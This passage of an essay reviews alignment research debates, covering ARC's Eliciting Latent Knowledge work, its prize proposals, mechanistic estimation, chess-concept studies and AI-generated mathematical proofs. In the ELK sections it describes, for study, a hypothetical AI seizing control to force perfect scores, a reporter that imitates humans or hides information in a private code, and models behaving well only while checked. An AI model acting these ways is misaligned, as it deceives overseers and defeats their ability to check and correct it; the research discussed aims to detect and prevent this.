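Christiano conceded a lot about amplification. In 2018 he hoped that a large enough group of assisted people could understand whatever a model had learned. Three years later, he and his co-authors thought it quite possible that no affordable group could. They also wrote that MIRI's researchers deserved "significant epistemic credit" for working on ontology identification long before Christiano's group did, and that Yudkowsky had described essentially the same failure as the human simulator.

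"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not concede that a safe system must be less capable. The predictor in its vault example learns by ordinary gradient descent, so it has the same concepts as a competitor's predictor. People don't have to break up its task or rediscover its concepts, because they only need truthful answers to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room. This avoids the translation problem that Wei Dai raised, but only if someone can train a reporter, the part of the system that answers questions, to answer truthfully.

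Amplification was also still part of the larger plan, which Christiano and colleagues illustrated with an AI called Cakey. Cakey learns to bake good cakes and eventually takes over the world so that people have to give every cake full marks. To avoid this, a developer would search for instructions that let a person with AI helpers bake equally well. If the best instructions included an opaque model of the world, a truthful reporter would connect it to things people care about, such as whether anyone is alive. The assisted person could then score possible futures, and the developer would train a new AI on those scores. Christiano and colleagues thought much of the plan's difficulty lay in the reporter.

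### 197 proposals

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to train a truthful reporter. Its *ELK prize results* (2022) reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. The winning proposals survived the counterexamples ARC had already published, and ARC then described new ones.

Many entrants suggested giving the human labellers AI assistants. ARC replied that its human simulator already imitates people with the best possible help, including people whose assistants had assistants of their own. Such a simulator might be too slow or complicated for training to find, or it might answer everything correctly. But ARC said relying on either possibility would require a new argument.

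Others proposed training the reporter on a series of increasingly careful judges, hoping it would extend the pattern until it reported the truth. ARC objected that the reporter might instead imitate a judge only slightly better than any in the data, and a clever enough robber could still fool that judge.

One prize-winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI, usually to guess the predictor's activations. The natural language autoencoders of 2026 use a very similar test. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter learns a private code, hiding information in details people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Similar codes can arise in the autoencoders. ARC considered the counterexample fairly pessimistic, because consistency checks might make such codes hard to learn.

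Another proposal, closer to iterated amplification, is to train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and adjust the reporter slightly for each one. If the first reporter is truthful, small adjustments might keep the later ones truthful.

ARC replied that a predictor may acquire a completely new way of predicting. Its example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A predictor could follow every cell, or it could track "gliders", shapes that move across the grid. There may be nothing useful halfway between the two. When the predictor starts using gliders, the reporter needs a whole new translation for them, and the reporter may find it simpler to start imitating people instead. This also weakens Christiano's earlier hope that an overseer can keep up if each model is only slightly stronger than the last.

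### Explanations that no person can read

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most interested in examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. For example, if the diamond is there at minute ten, it is probably still there at minute eleven. A translator's answers follow this rule because the predictor represents an object that stays where it is, whereas a simulator's answers follow it because the simulator generates a story that people would find consistent. A method that could trace these reasons could tell the two apart.

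The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since worked on defining such an explanation. One application would be to learn why the predicted video normally shows a diamond, and to raise an alarm when it shows one for a different reason. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture, and it is mostly "on the back burner" while ARC tries to explain why models perform well at all.

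The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes these explanations as formal objects that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm, rather than a person, reads the explanation and estimates something about the network's behaviour, such as how often it would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a one in a million chance. Finding the combined rate by testing random inputs would take about 10^18 tries. An algorithm using an explanation that identifies the three failures could estimate each rate separately, with about three million tries in all, and multiply the results.

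ARC wants these estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that the algorithm never extrapolates from behaviour it has examined to behaviour it hasn't. For example, a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible cases. If it outputs 1 in each of the hundred cases someone tries, ordinary sampling would put its average output at 1. A mechanistic algorithm with no explanation for the pattern and a default estimate of 0 would count only those hundred cases and estimate about 0.0001. This is sensible when a model might behave well only while someone is checking.

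ARC hopes to build the explanation alongside the network as it trains, using about the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* calls doubling the computation "a small price to pay" for avoiding catastrophe. In 2018 Christiano wanted the extra computation to shrink towards nothing as systems grew.

Researchers have made progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. This is easy for a single unit. If the unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and x follows the standard bell curve, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

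For a whole network, Wu and colleagues start with the distribution of the inputs and use the weights to work out how its mean, spread and finer details of shape change at each layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their method was more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases its error was more than a hundred times smaller. Its advantage grew as the event whose probability they were estimating became rarer.

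But a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so these results don't yet bear on learned concepts. Trained networks are much harder to understand. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that perform simple tasks. The largest that ARC thought it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. A substantial effort to understand a network with 432 weights, which picks out the second-largest of ten numbers, failed.

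David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, left very sceptical of the plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he pointed out that some facts about data, such as "Obama" often following "Barack", have no deeper explanation. An algorithm has to accept these as given, but then it might also accept that a model always behaves well when asked. ARC replied in 2026 that the algorithm should prefer simple facts. The one about Obama takes up a tiny part of a model's weights, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the whole model. ARC hasn't tested whether this preference is enough to separate the two.

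Christiano has since returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes its work as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it, which he puts at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

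The riskier bet concerns the same comparison as the 2021 counterexample, but gradient descent is now supposed to explain as well as learn. If it can, the effort human science takes no longer matters, but the human simulator is still a problem. In the comments, Christiano suggests asking for the probability that something would "look horribly wrong" if people investigated. That probability should rise sharply when a model tries to take over, unless the model would succeed so completely that an investigation would find nothing. He thinks good answers to such questions would provide most of what he wants, but that this last case needs further philosophical work.

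Another commenter asked whether such an explanation of a chess program would contain the rules of chess. Christiano replied that the explanation should help predict how often the program wins and notice when it stops playing well. He said it might yield the rules if someone could ask a precise enough question, but it would "definitely not let you explain the rules of chess to a human".

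## Chess and mathematics: what people have learned from trained models

ARC's explanations would be for algorithms to use, so they wouldn't help people learn a chess program's concepts. People might still learn a model's concepts in some other way. Premise 2 of the objection was that people don't have many of the concepts that training finds and can't state them. Researchers have used chess to test how far that can change.

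AlphaZero suits the test because it learned chess only by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any person. Even so, much of what it learned was already familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could calculate many human chess concepts fairly accurately from the network's activations.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network, which has 270 million weights and plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's playing strength, accuracy dropped to between 50% and 65%. The 2018 critics would have expected this drop, but it doesn't prove that the deeper layers contain concepts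 people lack, since those layers may only blend familiar concepts to choose a move.

### Finding a concept that nobody has named

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have, then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters. The study appeared in *PNAS* in 2025.

They represented a concept as a list of numbers v, one for each activation in a layer of the network. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations z.

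To find v without any human labels, they used AlphaZero's search. From a given position, the search produces a line of play that it rates best and others that it rates clearly worse. Let z⁺(t) be the activations t moves into the best line, and z⁻(t) the activations at the same point in a worse one. Schut and colleagues looked for the smallest v, measured by adding up the sizes of its entries, such that

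v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t

So the concept has to be at least as strong throughout the best line as in the line that AlphaZero rejected. Setting every entry of v to zero would also meet this condition, so a useful search has to exclude that case. Keeping v small leaves most of its entries at zero, which removes irrelevant detail.

For example, suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) in the best line and (2, 3, 4) in the worse one. The list (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 5 and 3, so it passes. The list (0, 0, 1) gives 1 and 4, so it fails. Real layers are far larger, and each concept had to pass many such comparisons, including some with lines that diverged from the best one a few moves later. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

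Most of the lists that pass are of no use to a chess player, so Schut and colleagues then applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. They collected positions where the concept was important, trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on the right moves in some of them, and checked whether it improved on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. Schut and colleagues had chosen two late layers where AlphaZero's games, despite having less varied board positions, produced a wider range of activations than human games did. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would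 pass both.

One of the surviving concepts appears in a position where White's queen and rooks point at a weakened black king. Most strong players would capture with a rook and press the attack. AlphaZero moves the queen back to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on the king and gives Black plenty of time, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and add that such labels are hard to write without oversimplifying.

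### Teaching it to four champions

All four players had won a world championship in classical chess, fast chess or the women's event. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of positions without help. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and finally tried a new set of positions. Nobody explained the concepts in words. The table shows the share of positions in which each player found AlphaZero's move.

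| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First grandmaster | 0% | 42% |
| Second grandmaster | 33% | 58% |
| Third grandmaster | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth grandmaster | 38% | 44% |

Every player improved, and the players' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans. But these percentages are based on very few positions. The fourth player's gain is one extra position out of 16, and the third player's is two out of 12. A player with a constant one-in-three chance on each position would gain at least two out of 12 by luck about a quarter of the time. The first player's rise from zero is much harder to attribute to luck.

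All four also went through the same procedure, so it's hard to tell whether they learned the particular concepts or just got used to looking for the sort of move AlphaZero tends to play. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Schut and colleagues call the study "preliminary" and a proof of concept, which seems right.

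The filters limit the result more than the number of players does. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned from examples, so their scores don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Many of the rejected lists were probably noise, so the 97.6% is not the share that people couldn't learn. The method also assumes that a concept is a simple direction in the activations, and would miss one that the network stores in a more complicated way.

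Even so, the study seriously weakens the case for a strong version of premise 2. Some people can learn a concept that the network found in training and that no person taught it, though they still can't state it very well. The grandmasters learned it much as a translator learns French, from whole examples and with the help of a skill that took them decades to build. This supports high-bandwidth oversight, where a member can look at the whole board, but it doesn't help a member who sees only one square at a time.

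### New words for a model's concepts

Grandmasters are so good at learning from positions that they can manage without words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will usually need new words. Its example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised the commentators, and nobody has fully explained it. AlphaGo may have recognised some general pattern that players have no name for.

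Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary language may be able to replace a new word, but they think it would be too clumsy to use. If people had to describe a house every time they meant one, they would never have coined "courthouse" or "houseboat". They also think a new word protects researchers from being misled by a familiar one. OpenAI once found a single activation that tracked whether a review was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron", which encourages readers to assume that the activation represents what people mean by sentiment.

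They grant that a word only makes a concept easier to refer to, and that people still have to learn what it means. To be learnable, the concept has to be just beyond what the learner already understands, as AlphaZero's ideas were for the four champions. A weaker player might learn nothing from the same examples.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this with language models. They added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of a concept such as flattery or wrong answers. The model then behaved accordingly when the word appeared in a prompt. It could also say what the word meant. For example, one model described the word for wrong answers as meaning a lack of complete or meaningful answers. The researchers checked such descriptions by putting them into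 prompts in place of the word and measuring whether they had the same effect.

Some descriptions passed this check but made no sense to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) retells a case in which a model had learned a new word for single-sentence answers and offered "lack" as a synonym. Asking the model for "a lack answer" made its answers much shorter. So a model can put a concept into an English word that works on models but teaches a person nothing. The facts about honey that ruined a model's mathematics were a similar case.

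Most of the concepts in these experiments were also ones people already had, such as the length of a text. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people can teach a model a new word than that people can learn a new idea from a model.

### The cheapest way to connect a network

In mathematics, a model's ideas come in a form that people know how to read. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network.

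Suppose a company wants to connect four towns by cable. The possible links are A–B for 1 million dollars, B–C for 2 million, A–C for 3 million, C–D for 4 million and B–D for 5 million. A simple method considers the links from cheapest to most expensive and skips any that would close a loop. It takes A–B and B–C, skips A–C because A and C are already connected, and takes C–D, for a total of 7 million dollars.

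Sorting the links by cost is the slow part, taking roughly 20 steps per link for a million links. A linear-time algorithm needs only a fixed number of steps per link, however large the network is. A linear-time algorithm that makes random choices was already known. The best method without random choices took about n·α(n) steps for a network of size n, where α(n) grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. Closing that gap makes almost no practical difference, so the new result is interesting mainly for its ideas.

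Those ideas came from GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the paper's statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with minimal intellectual help from people. Khanna, Putterman and Song checked the work carefully, then simplified and clarified it.

For this one algorithm, premise 2 no longer holds. Any new concepts it needed are now in a paper that three people understood well enough to simplify, so other researchers can study and reuse those concepts. Christiano had said that many people can divide up anything they can formalise, and a proof is a good example. Each step follows from earlier ones by known rules, so different readers can check different parts. For many of the new results, a computer has also checked every step in Lean.

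But the three of them didn't acquire the ability to produce the next such algorithm. A small example shows why the two come apart. Take the claim that n⁴ + 4 is never prime when n is a whole number greater than 1. The proof is one line:

n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2)² − (2n)² = (n² + 2n + 2)(n² − 2n + 2)

For n = 3, this gives 85 = 17 × 5. Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm the identity in a minute by multiplying out the brackets. The line doesn't show why anyone would think of adding and subtracting 4n², or what else they tried first. A proof leaves this out because its correctness doesn't depend on it.

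When a model finds a proof, the information that guided what it tried is spread over its weights. Mathematicians can ask the model why it tried an idea, but the answer is more text generated from the same weights, and no program like Lean can check whether it gives the real reason.

Readers recover some of the judgement by studying results. Someone who has seen the trick for factoring n⁴ + 4 will probably try completing a square the next time they can't factor a sum. Mathematicians have always trained their judgement this way, and they can do the same with proofs from a model. But this is slow, and the model is meanwhile being trained on more problems than any person could read.

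Both sides of the 2018 dispute can therefore claim the spanning-tree result. It helps Christiano's case because people could use what the model found without sharing its judgement. They could rely on the checks, much as he thought a group could rely on Ramanujan's intuition because it worked. But experts had failed for decades to supply that judgement, and a model trained by gradient descent supplied it, which helps Wei Dai's case. A developer who used only the concepts people had already adopted would still not have the algorithm. No amplified group took part, so the result doesn't show whether one could have found it.

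### Making sense of "alien craziness"

A proof can be checked without anyone understanding it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for a wide range of optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method is as hard as solving the hardest problems of their type. The next day, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a Lean certificate, and that apparently almost none of the new proofs had been understood by anyone yet.

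Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards this conjecture for much of her career. Her first reaction was that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. It relied on a new kind of code, which is a way of representing information with redundancy. The code was built by a strange recursive construction and matched neither of the codes she expected. She called it "some alien craziness". To find out what one central component was meant to do, she had to ask a model to piece together claims from all over the paper.

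About three weeks later, she gave two lectures on the proof. By then she had studied it with Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, several other leading experts, and GPT-6 Astra. Aaronson thought she probably understood it as well as anyone. This is the most encouraging case here for people's ability to learn a model's concepts. The code looked alien to a specialist in October, and before mid-November she was due to explain it on a whiteboard in two hours, starting with an hour of background.

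It was also close to the most favourable case possible. The learners were among the few people who had spent decades on the problem, they had the model to help them, and they concentrated on one result out of hundreds. Yudkowsky's pupils, who begin the morning with arithmetic, would have had none of these advantages. The effort matters too, because a scheme that needs several of the world's experts to spend weeks absorbing each new idea would fall behind a rival that simply uses the idea.

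Some new proofs are easier to relate to known ideas. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture about the permanent, a formula that resembles the better-known determinant. For a 2×2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is easy to compute for large tables, and the conjecture is that the permanent isn't. Aaronson had read only a little of the two proofs by the following day, but he could see that both end with diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list. He called this "the oldest trick in the book". So part of what a model finds may be a new arrangement of ideas people already have, and people learn those parts quickly.

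People could check a proof without understanding it long before AI. Lance Fortnow, another computer scientist, gives an example from 1985 in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). As a new graduate student, he spent many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, which he couldn't give. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

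Fortnow hopes that people, perhaps working with AI, will write simpler versions of the new proofs too. His own experience suggests that this can work, and that the help may come from a new proof rather than a closer reading of the old one. He also admits that he gave up on fully understanding some famous human proofs. Mathematicians already trusted results whose ideas most of them didn't understand.

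### A conference that asks for videos

The same separation now worries the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier for someone to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. The conference's programme committee fears that some speakers won't be able to answer basic questions about their own papers.

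For the 2027 conference, every submission therefore needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI to write the paper and prepare the slides, but according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the presentation has to reflect their own understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's quality. They may also use AI to help check the proofs. The committee evidently expects good explanations to remain scarce even as correct proofs become easy to obtain.

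The committee describes a danger but doesn't measure it. The STOC list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, but that count doesn't measure how many authors understood their own papers. The videos might, since they test whether a person has understood the ideas in a proof, but the reviewers are keeping them private.
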